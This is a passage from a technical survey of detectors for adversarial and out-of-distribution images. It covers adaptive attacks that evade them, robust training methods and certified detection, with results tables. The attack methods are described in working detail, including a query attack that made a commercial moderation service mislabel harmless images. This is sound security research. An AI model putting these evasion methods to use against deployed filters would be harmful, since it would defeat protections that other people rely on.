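All these attacks need a gradient, and some detectors don't provide a useful one. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' count of nearest neighbours changes only in whole numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, such as a count in which more distant neighbours contribute less. The attacker then follows the approximation's gradient and checks the result against the real detector.

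Bryniarski and colleagues did this for the steganalysis detector, which rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels to whole numbers and counts how often each pair of differences occurs. They replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation. They also replaced the detector's original classifier with a small neural network, so the 99% in the table shows that pixel differences are a weak basis for detection but is less direct evidence about the detector as published.

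A smooth substitute for a function works only if the function is already almost smooth. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector by Hu and colleagues that rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. The second check is meant to catch images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence. Hu and colleagues had tested the detector against an adaptive attack with four loss terms, two of which needed substitutes, and the attack had failed.

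Tramèr and colleagues did not use the detector's gradient. They made a high-confidence adversarial example with PGD and blended it with the clean image, using a binary search to find a blend that withstood noise and was neither too close to the class boundary nor too far from it. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

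### Why an attacker usually has room: a linear model

A linear model gives some idea of why the extra condition costs the attacker so little. It is an illustration, not a description of any real detector. Let the classifier's score be $w^\top x$, and suppose that the detector watches $k$ perpendicular directions in pixel space and rejects an image that has moved at all along any of them. The attacker can use only the other directions. If a share $\rho$ of the squared length of $w$ lies within the watched directions, the largest change in the score that a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can cause is

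$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Without the detector, it would be $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$.

Suppose the detector monitors 512 of the 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, and these directions are unrelated to the class gradient $w$. Then $\rho$ is about 512/3072, or one sixth, and the attack keeps about $\sqrt{5/6} \approx 91\%$ of its Euclidean strength. A perturbation about 10% longer makes up the difference. The error at distance 0.23 in the earlier random-noise example moves to 0.25, still well within the usual budget of 0.5.

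If the class gradient lies entirely within the watched directions, $\rho$ is 1 and no attack passes. Watching $w$ alone would be enough. Otherwise, the watched directions must contain most of the gradient before the detector has much effect. To push the error at 0.23 beyond the budget of 0.5, they must contain about 79% of the squared length of $w$.

A real detector receives only the attacked copy of an image, so it cannot tell how far the image has moved from the original photograph, although the model assumes that it can. It also has to accept ordinary airplanes. An attacker can therefore move the representation of a truck as far as necessary in the watched directions, provided that it ends up where the representations of airplanes normally lie. This applies even to a detector that reads the last hidden layer, which seems to be in a favourable position because the classifier computes the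 label from that layer alone.

### Detection before and after the attack adapts

Carlini and Wagner measured how hard it is to evade ten detectors, several of which read hidden layers or use randomised copies of the network. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so they measured difficulty by the perturbation's extra Euclidean length rather than by a drop in success rate. In the table, "Detected" refers to the same attack before they adapted it to the detector. A dash means that the detector did so badly on the unadapted attack that they saw no need for another.

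| Detector | Dataset | Detected before adapting | Mean length with no detector | Mean length when evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on activations (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | Yes, rate not given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | No | | – |
| Variance under dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
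| Variance under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Main components of inner layers (Li and Li) | MNIST | 62%, with 37% false positives | | – |
| Main components of inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 56%, with 40% false positives | | – |

Evading Metzen and colleagues' detector required perturbations 34% larger, but at 0.227 they were still less than half the usual limit and invisible to a person. The figures for Li and Li's detector refer to the first of several stages, each of which can reject an image. Together, the stages rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

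The kernel density detector worked far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it was the most effective of the ten detectors, and evading it took perturbations large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so a rule that rejects low densities was useless. Feinman and colleagues had used other attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that attacked images had lower densities, which suggests that the low density was a property of those attacks.

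To evade the density check on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example. They then added a penalty that applied only while the example's density was lower than the median training image's, so the attack didn't perturb the image further to raise its density beyond that level. They initially estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total.

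The detector based on dropout variance was harder to evade. The first attack used the extra-class construction, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. The detector computes variance from the class probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent made little progress. The second attack used several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that all the copies gave the target label. When the copies agree, the variance is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

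The average perturbation on CIFAR-10 was about five times longer with the detector than without it, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call the detector the only one of the ten defences they did not completely break. It did even better when measured against a fixed limit on perturbation length, since the mean of 1.1 is more than twice the usual limit of 0.5. A stronger attack might find shorter perturbations.

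Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen and colleagues' detector on separate halves of the MNIST data and attacked one with full knowledge of it. The adversarial examples also evaded the other copy 84% of the time, and 98% when the perturbations were 28% larger. In this test, the attacker still knew the classifier and lacked only the second detector's parameters.

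### Retraining the detector on the new attacks

A defender can add the evasive images to the detector's training data. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested how much this helps, using the same noise test that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. They also built a stronger version of the test, a small neural network that takes as input the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies. All their experiments used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate.

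Their attack imitates average logits rather than those of a single natural image. For each class $t$, they computed the mean logits $m_t$ of clean images and the mean logits $m'_t$ of noisy ones. The attack then minimises

$$\tfrac14\lVert z(x') - m_t\rVert_2 + \tfrac34\lVert z(x'+\delta) - m'_t\rVert_2$$

where $z$ stands for the logits and $\delta$ is random noise. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at one of the noise levels they tested.

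| Attack | Original noise test | Neural network on the same logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the classifier | 99.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary attack, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitation of average logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The second row shows the kind of adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues considered when they proposed the test. Someone who tested no further would have concluded that the neural network was a strong detector.

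Hosseini and colleagues next trained the network on images from the imitation attack, and it caught 62.7% of them. They then added the new detector's loss to the attack, and detection fell to 1.7%. Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitation attacks but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at itself. It rejected 5% of clean images at the same threshold, so it was more likely to reject a clean image than one attacked to evade it.

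They conclude that a detector cannot rely on the logits. That is probably right for an ordinary classifier, but the experiment tested only one small detector design for 25 rounds and does not rule out every other design. The linear model suggests that the detector failed because retraining it could change what it flagged but not how easily a small perturbation moves the logits, since the classifier stayed the same throughout.

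*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also trains the detector rather than the classifier, and describes the training as a minimax game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and the defender changes the detector's weights to lower it. Nobody can solve this game exactly, so the method approximates the attacker with an iterative gradient attack such as PGD. As in adversarial training of a classifier, the detector learns to resist only the attacks that this approximation finds.

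### Attacking all layers at once

A detector that compares several layers could be much harder to evade than one that reads only the last, because an attacked image of a truck might match an airplane at one layer and look abnormal at another. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* with the statistical indistinguishability attack, which perturbs a set of images together so that their hidden representations have the same distribution as those of natural images.

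The attack uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure of difference between two sets with which Grosse and colleagues tested pixel values. It minimises

$$\gamma \sum_i \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X') + \sum_j L(\theta, x'_j, t_j)$$

where $X'$ is the set of attacked images and $X_g$ is a set of natural images to which the classifier gives the same target labels. $\mathrm{MMD}_i$ compares their representations at layer $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much evasion counts relative to changing the labels. Kaya and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.03, just below 8/255, on 250 images at a time.

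Researchers attacked one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, then ran a statistical test at every layer on sets of 100 attacked images. When they targeted the last hidden layer, the detector built for that layer caught the attack only 1% of the time, but tests at most of the earlier layers still caught it 80% to 100% of the time. When they targeted the fifth layer, detection fell to 3% there but stayed at 100% at the fourteenth. Some attacks also worked at a layer they didn't target. For example, attacking the eighth layer also hid the images at the eleventh, probably because the two layers extract similar features.

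These results imply that a detector reading only one layer gives no protection against an attacker who targets that layer, although a detector reading another layer can still detect the attacker's images.

The attacker overcame this difficulty by including all the layers in the sum. The attack still changed 97% of the labels, and tests on 100 images reported an attack between 0% and 3% of the time at every layer, which is no more than chance. Raising γ made the attack harder to detect, but it also changed fewer labels. With tests on 300 images, a detector on the last hidden layer reported an attack 20% of the time at γ = 1, when the attack changed 100% of the labels. These figures fell to 6% and 97% at γ = 32, and to 0.3% and 58% at γ = 128.

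Copying a single natural image does not achieve the same thing. Kaya and colleagues tried to match one airplane image at all layers at once, and tests on 100 images still detected an attack 78% of the time, averaged across the layers. They found that two images close together at one layer may be far apart at another. When they ranked the distances between pictures of ships and horses, the correlation between the rankings was 0.77 for the second and fifth layers, but only 0.16 for the second and fourteenth.

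Their own attack does not require an image to resemble the same natural image at every layer. In one case, it changed a picture of a candle so that the classifier labelled it "bow tie". The attacked image was close to some natural image at each of three layers, but the nearest was an orange at the seventh, a lampshade at the twelfth and a bow tie at the seventeenth.

The attack was designed to evade tests on whole sets of images, but it also worked against detectors that examine one image at a time. The next table shows the share of clean images each detector would have to reject to catch 95% of attacks. A detector that guessed at random would have to reject 95% of them.

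| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Statistical indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian mixture on the last hidden layer (Zheng and Hong) | 34% | 92% |
| Noise test on the logits (Roth and colleagues) | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers (Raghuram and colleagues) | 83% | 90% |

We can learn little about adaptation from the last row because Raghuram and colleagues' detector already did badly against PGD in this test, even though it compares the layers in a way that should expose a mismatch. It did well against another standard attack that makes smaller changes.

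The attacked images did not match natural ones perfectly. When Kaya and colleagues gave the best detector 2,000 attacked images, half for tuning and half for testing, it reported an attack 78% of the time. So Grosse and colleagues' claim that the two distributions differ may still hold for these images, but few defenders could collect 2,000 images known to come from one attacker.

The attack also depends on access to the classifier. Kaya and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and used them against a separately trained network of the same design. Only 46% fooled the second network, and tests on 100 images at its most revealing layer detected an attack 84% of the time, compared with 3% when the attacker had access to the target network. Keeping the classifier secret hindered the attacker far more than keeping only the detector secret did in Carlini and Wagner's experiment.

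### The lesson of thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no researchers who proposed a defence in 2017 tested an adaptive attack on it, but that one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors and others classifiers meant to resist attacks. Almost all had already been evaluated against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen.

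The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Several defenders had added a loss term for each part of their defence, which made the total loss hard to optimise. Others had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In some cases, even with perfect optimisation, the loss could have reached its best value without the attack evading the defence.

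No single method would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two defences that they broke completely. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a detector unless someone has found out why the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout-variance detector would have made it look much stronger than it was. Adaptive tests have also exposed weaknesses in detectors that read the hidden states of language models.

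The defense by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde held up better than the other twelve. They trained a separate detector for each class, using adversarial training so that the detector for "airplane" would reject perturbed pictures of anything else. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The original adaptive attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the predicted label matters. For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues instead made the classifier choose that label, then raised the score of that label's detector. Their attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate.

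In the other version, the detectors choose the label, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. This is lower than adversarial training of a single classifier achieves, but far from zero. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

Robust training also makes it harder to imitate natural representations. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail against an adversarially trained classifier, because a small perturbation can hardly move its logits to those of another class. Kaya and colleagues tried their attack on Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, the attack changed 42% of the labels, and tests on 300 of the attacked images detected an attack 37% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary classifier. At 0.07, more than twice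 the usual budget, it changed 82% of the labels, and the detection rate rose only to 46%.

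## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors themselves

An attacker can also target a general OOD detector, even though it is designed to reject anything unlike the training data, which would include adversarial examples if they are out-of-distribution. Like a classifier, the detector computes its score from the pixels, so an attacker can follow the gradient of that score. As with the linear score for "truck", a coordinated change can move a score for "familiar" much further than random noise of the same size.

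An attacker can exploit this in two ways. The first, described in the previous section, is to start with a normal image, such as a truck, and change it until the classifier labels it "airplane" and the detector accepts it. The second is to start with an image from outside the ten classes, such as a handwritten digit, and change it until the classifier confidently labels it "airplane" and the detector accepts it. In the second attack, the attacker often has to pursue only one goal, because many OOD detectors treat low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar image. Raising the probability of "airplane" then both produces the label and evades the detector.

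The perturbation budget also has a different purpose in the second attack, because a digit has no correct label among the ten classes. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to keep the budget. The attacker may want to preserve the image's content, such as a company logo beside a road. A small budget also shows how close the wrongly accepted images are to arbitrary ones.

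### Perturbed OOD images

Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first, ODIN, scales down the logits and slightly changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence, which separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) images better than the plain softmax probability does. The second, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns to assign equal probability to every class for synthetic images near the class boundaries. At a 5% false positive rate, the detectors detected close to 85% of unmodified OOD images.

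The attack used 100 steps of PGD to raise the probability of a randomly chosen class. The table gives the share of perturbed OOD images that each detector missed.

| Source of the OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
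| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The highest figure, 99.8%, is for digits at twice the usual budget. At the usual budget, ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of each type of image except noise. Its success on noise depended on the network. With another CIFAR-10 classifier, it missed nearly all the perturbed noise images.

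The calibrated classifier seems much stronger, but probably because PGD failed to find images that the detector would accept. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the miss rate did not approach 100%. Without that limit, an attacker could replace the digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. Such images therefore existed, and gradient masking would explain why PGD missed them. Sehwag and colleagues also suspect uninformative gradients.

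Adversarial training of the classifier gave less protection on OOD images than on normal images. At 8/255, PGD forced a randomly chosen label on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of the VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of the noise images. Digits were harder to attack, at 5.1%. Adversarial training makes a network more robust near its training images, and most OOD images lie farther away.

The attack works without access to the network's weights. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 digits, clothing pictures and noise images that a commercial content-moderation service labelled "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they made the service assign each image every one of its other four labels, including "explicit" and "drugs". Someone could flood human moderators with such harmless images.

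### Detectors designed to withstand attacks

By 2022, several groups had proposed OOD detectors with defences against this kind of attack. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested them with end-to-end PGD, which follows the gradient of the detector's score through the whole network. With a budget of 8/255, they attacked CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar, OOD images to make them look familiar, or both. The table gives the AUROC. The values in the first three rows and the last are averages over eight OOD datasets.

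| Detector | No attack | CIFAR-10 images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.606 | 0.261 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD (Azizmalayeri and colleagues) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

OSAD trains on attacked normal images and adds layers that remove noise. ALOE trains on attacked normal and OOD images, while ATOM defends only against attacks on OOD images. The table's results for OSAD and ALOE use OpenMax, a scoring rule that recalibrates the class probabilities.

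When PGD attacked both sets, every earlier detector did worse than guessing, because it usually scored the attacked OOD images as more familiar than the attacked normal ones. This column exaggerates the danger in many applications, because someone trying to get an OOD image past a detector controls that image but not other people's photographs. The fourth column, where only the OOD images are attacked, is the relevant one for those applications. In that column, OSAD and ALOE did slightly better than guessing, which is still far too weak for a filter.

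The original evaluations had used weaker attacks. ALOE was tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and OSAD was tested with attacks on the classifier rather than the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared these two targets, perturbing only the normal images. OSAD's AUROC was 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the detector.

In these tests, a detector is right when it accepts an attacked truck, because the image still shows a truck. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also objects to treating attacked normal images as OOD. A detector that is robust in this sense is therefore not an adversarial-example detector. It passes the attacked truck to the classifier, which still has to label it correctly.

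### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the classifier

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether general OOD detectors catch ordinary adversarial examples. They attacked only the classifier and evaluated 16 post-hoc detectors, which work with an already trained classifier. Against PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, eleven of the 16 had an AUROC below 0.5. The table shows four of the detectors; the PGD budget on ImageNet was 4/255.

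| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.9995 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

PGD makes the classifier very confident of the wrong label, whereas DeepFool leaves confidence low. The softmax detector looks for low confidence, so it tends to accept PGD's examples, and an attacker can defeat it with PGD without knowing it exists. Lorenz and colleagues noted the Mahalanobis detectors as a partial exception.

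One proposed roadmap for evaluating OOD detectors has four levels. The first tests the detector against strong standard attacks, and the second uses larger datasets and other networks. The third requires a worked-out strategy to counter the attack, and the fourth includes adaptive attacks and perturbed OOD images. Under the proposal, every new detector should pass through at least the first level, but withstanding adaptive attacks is not the ultimate goal.

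This is reasonable for a detector that watches for nightfall or unfamiliar objects, because nobody chooses those inputs to exploit its weak points. I don't think it is reasonable for a detector relied on to stop an attacker. The first level cannot replace the fourth, as the Mahalanobis row illustrates. An almost perfect result on ImageNet dropped to chance when the attack changed from PGD to DeepFool, even though neither attack took the detector into account.

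### Training for low confidence over a whole neighbourhood

The main remedy is adversarial training on OOD images. A simpler method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of OOD images. This lowers confidence on those images, but a small perturbation can restore it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which trains the classifier to have low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of each OOD image.

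Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, use this version of the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta,z,u)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary training on normal images. In the second, $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$, and the loss is

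$$L(\theta,z,u) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)$$

With ten classes, this loss is 2.30 when every class has probability 0.1. If an attack raises one class's probability to 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the loss is 6.12. PGD approximates the maximum loss, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Augustin and colleagues also proposed RATIO, which combines ACET with ordinary adversarial training by replacing the first term with the worst loss around each normal image. They tested all the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for normal images and 1 for OOD images.

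| Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, unmodified OOD images | AUROC, attacked OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 on normal images | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |

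ACET differs from outlier exposure only in that it searches the neighbourhood, so the rise from 0.087 to 0.819 is strong evidence for the method. ACET's robust accuracy is more surprising, because ACET never trains on attacked normal images. Augustin and colleagues explain that the network learns to ignore spurious patterns in OOD images, and that this carries over to normal images.

ACET is hard to train. Attempts with a larger network did not produce a good model, apparently because the attack stopped working partway through training. RATIO did not have this problem.

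ALOE's training objective is nearly the same as RATIO's, but with the maximum norm. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test, its AUROC on attacked OOD images was only 0.606. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, which can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, and trained ALOE on pictures of food, whereas RATIO was trained with the much more varied 80 Million Tiny Images. Either the attack budget or the training images could explain the difference from RATIO's result. They argue that ALOE works only when the OOD images used in training resemble those it is later given. Their own detector, ATD, therefore adds a generator that keeps producing hidden representations to fool the detector during training.

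Low confidence around the training images also does not ensure low confidence far from them. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks always reach high confidence somewhere far from the data. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network eventually behaves like a linear function, so the differences between the logits keep growing and the probability of one class approaches 1. ACET increased the multiplier needed to reach high confidence but could not prevent this. Valid pixel values cannot exceed 255, so the theorem does not by itself provide an attack that uses a valid image.

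### Certified detection

ACET relies on PGD to find the worst image in a neighbourhood, and PGD can miss it. A certified detector instead computes an upper bound on the score of every image in the neighbourhood. For the linear score, this bound is the original score plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a network, one method starts with the range each pixel value can take and bounds the activations layer by layer. If the upper bound on the score is below the detector's threshold, no attack within the budget can get that OOD image accepted.

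The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the limit is often too loose to be useful unless training keeps it tight. Such training can reduce accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues report that a network trained to have certified labels on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached only 27.1% accuracy on clean images. Certified low confidence on OOD images is a weaker requirement, so it may reduce accuracy less.

A robustness guarantee must also cover out-of-distribution images to protect a classifier from attacks that start from them. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained for certified robustness with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Within that budget, PGD made the classifier assign a randomly chosen label to 0.6% of digits but 72.1% of ImageNet images.

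Random noise offers another route. Suppose that a detector scores many noisy copies of an image, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and decides by the median score. If a share $p$ of the copies score on the "reject" side of the threshold, the median stays on that side for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.1 and $p$ = 99%, this is about 0.23, calculated the same way as the distance to the nearest error in noise. But the detector has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If it scores 25 copies and all of them fall on the reject side, we can be 95% confident only that $p$ is above about 89%, which guarantees a distance of 0.12.

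### Results from 2024 to 2026

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a post-hoc detector that takes the median score over 25 noisy copies of an image (σ = 0.1). ROSS adds a bonus when the scores vary little between copies, provided that the median already indicates an in-distribution image. The paper reports measured robustness but no certified guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with OOD images attacked at 8/255, the AUROC was 0.038 for the softmax probability and 0.588 for the best version of ROSS.

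ROSS also outperformed PRO, the detector Chen, Yeh and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). PRO searches for the perturbation that makes an image seem least familiar and uses the perturbed image's score, because perturbation usually lowers the scores of OOD images more than those of normal ones. PRO's best AUROC in the same test was 0.196.

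An AUROC of 0.588 is still poor. At a 5% false positive rate, ROSS missed 82% of the attacked OOD images. The worst-case AUROC may be lower still, because PGD in this comparison used the gradient of the underlying score, not of the median over noisy copies. Tramèr and colleagues completed their attack on the noise test by averaging over noise.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) report much higher figures for AROS in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. AROS takes hidden representations from an adversarially trained classifier and creates artificial OOD representations in regions where normal ones are rare. An added layer then moves each representation step by step according to a differential equation. Training encourages normal and OOD representations to settle at separate stable points, so that the effect of a small perturbation fades as the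 representation moves.

One test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, as the OOD data. It applied 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 to both sets.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, adaptive version of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 |
| RODEO, which uses a large pre-trained model | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
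| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 |

ATD's AUROC was 0.693 in its own paper, where the eight OOD datasets included easy ones such as handwritten digits. The choice of OOD images can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector.

AROS's result is a large improvement if it holds up. But the stability theorem applies only to sufficiently small changes, and Mirzaei and Mathis do not compute how small, so AROS has no certificate at 8/255. When they trained the same design without the terms that encourage stability, its AUROC under PGD was 0.176. Nearly all the robustness therefore comes from a layer that damps perturbations, which could also damp the gradients that PGD needs. AUROC drops only modestly further under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and this is some evidence against gradient masking. Still, after what happened to the thirteen defences that Tramèr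 and colleagues examined, I would want to see someone else design an attack specifically for AROS before relying on the 0.764.

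## What robust detection implies, and how to judge a detector's claims

The best test of a detector is an attack designed for it, but designing one takes skill, and if the attack fails, a better one may still exist. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a quick check that needs no attack. He proves that any detector robust at distance ε yields a classifier robust at distance ε/2. This classifier would be far too slow to use, but building it takes no extra training data. Researchers can therefore check a claim about a detector against the much better evidence they have on how robust classifiers can be.

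### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either outputs a label or rejects the image, written ⊥. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ with label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \epsilon$$

A system with a detector is allowed to reject attacked images, but rejecting the clean image counts as an error. Otherwise, a system that rejected everything would be perfectly robust. A system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust.

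The new classifier handles an image $\hat{x}$, attacked or not, in up to three steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for an image that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to $\hat{x}$. The search cannot come up empty, because the original $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

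$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Every accepted image within ε of $x$ has the label $y$, so the classifier's answer is right.

For example, suppose ε is 8 levels out of 255, and the attacker uses half of it to change a red value in a truck image from 120 to 124. The search covers red values from 120 to 128, a range that includes the original value and stays within 8 levels of it.

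The classifier is so slow because its search covers about $10^{2931}$ images, with nine possible levels for each of 3,072 values. Gradient descent would be much faster, but it would lose the guarantee because it could miss the accepted images. Accuracy on clean images does not fall, since the classifier copies the detector's label whenever the detector accepts.

Tramèr compares the construction to an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is an invalid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message and reading 110 as 111. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the search for a nearby accepted image corresponds to the correction.

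### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can check whether all images within ε/2 of its input get the same label, and reject the input if they don't. Suppose an attacker changes a truck image by up to ε. The image halfway between the original and the attacked image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image "truck" because it is robust around the original. If the detector accepts the attacked image, that image must have the same label as the halfway image, which is "truck".

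Building a detector from a robust classifier reduces clean accuracy. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of a class boundary, even an unattacked one, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites, trained in 2021 without extra data, had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The construction would turn it into a detector that withstands attacks at 8/255 on about 79% of images and rejects or mislabels the other 21% even when they are clean.

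A certified classifier can do the check quickly by computing a proof that the label is constant around an image. It sometimes fails to find a proof for an image that is safe, so it rejects more images than an exhaustive search would.

The two constructions also imply that if robust classification at some distance provably needs more training data or sacrifices clean accuracy, so does robust detection at twice that distance. (For the loss of clean accuracy, Tramèr's text gives half the distance, which appears to be a slip.) Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to train do not extend to detectors, because the classifier built from a detector is slow. The theorem also depends on the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels changed, violates that inequality.

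### When clean images of two classes are close together

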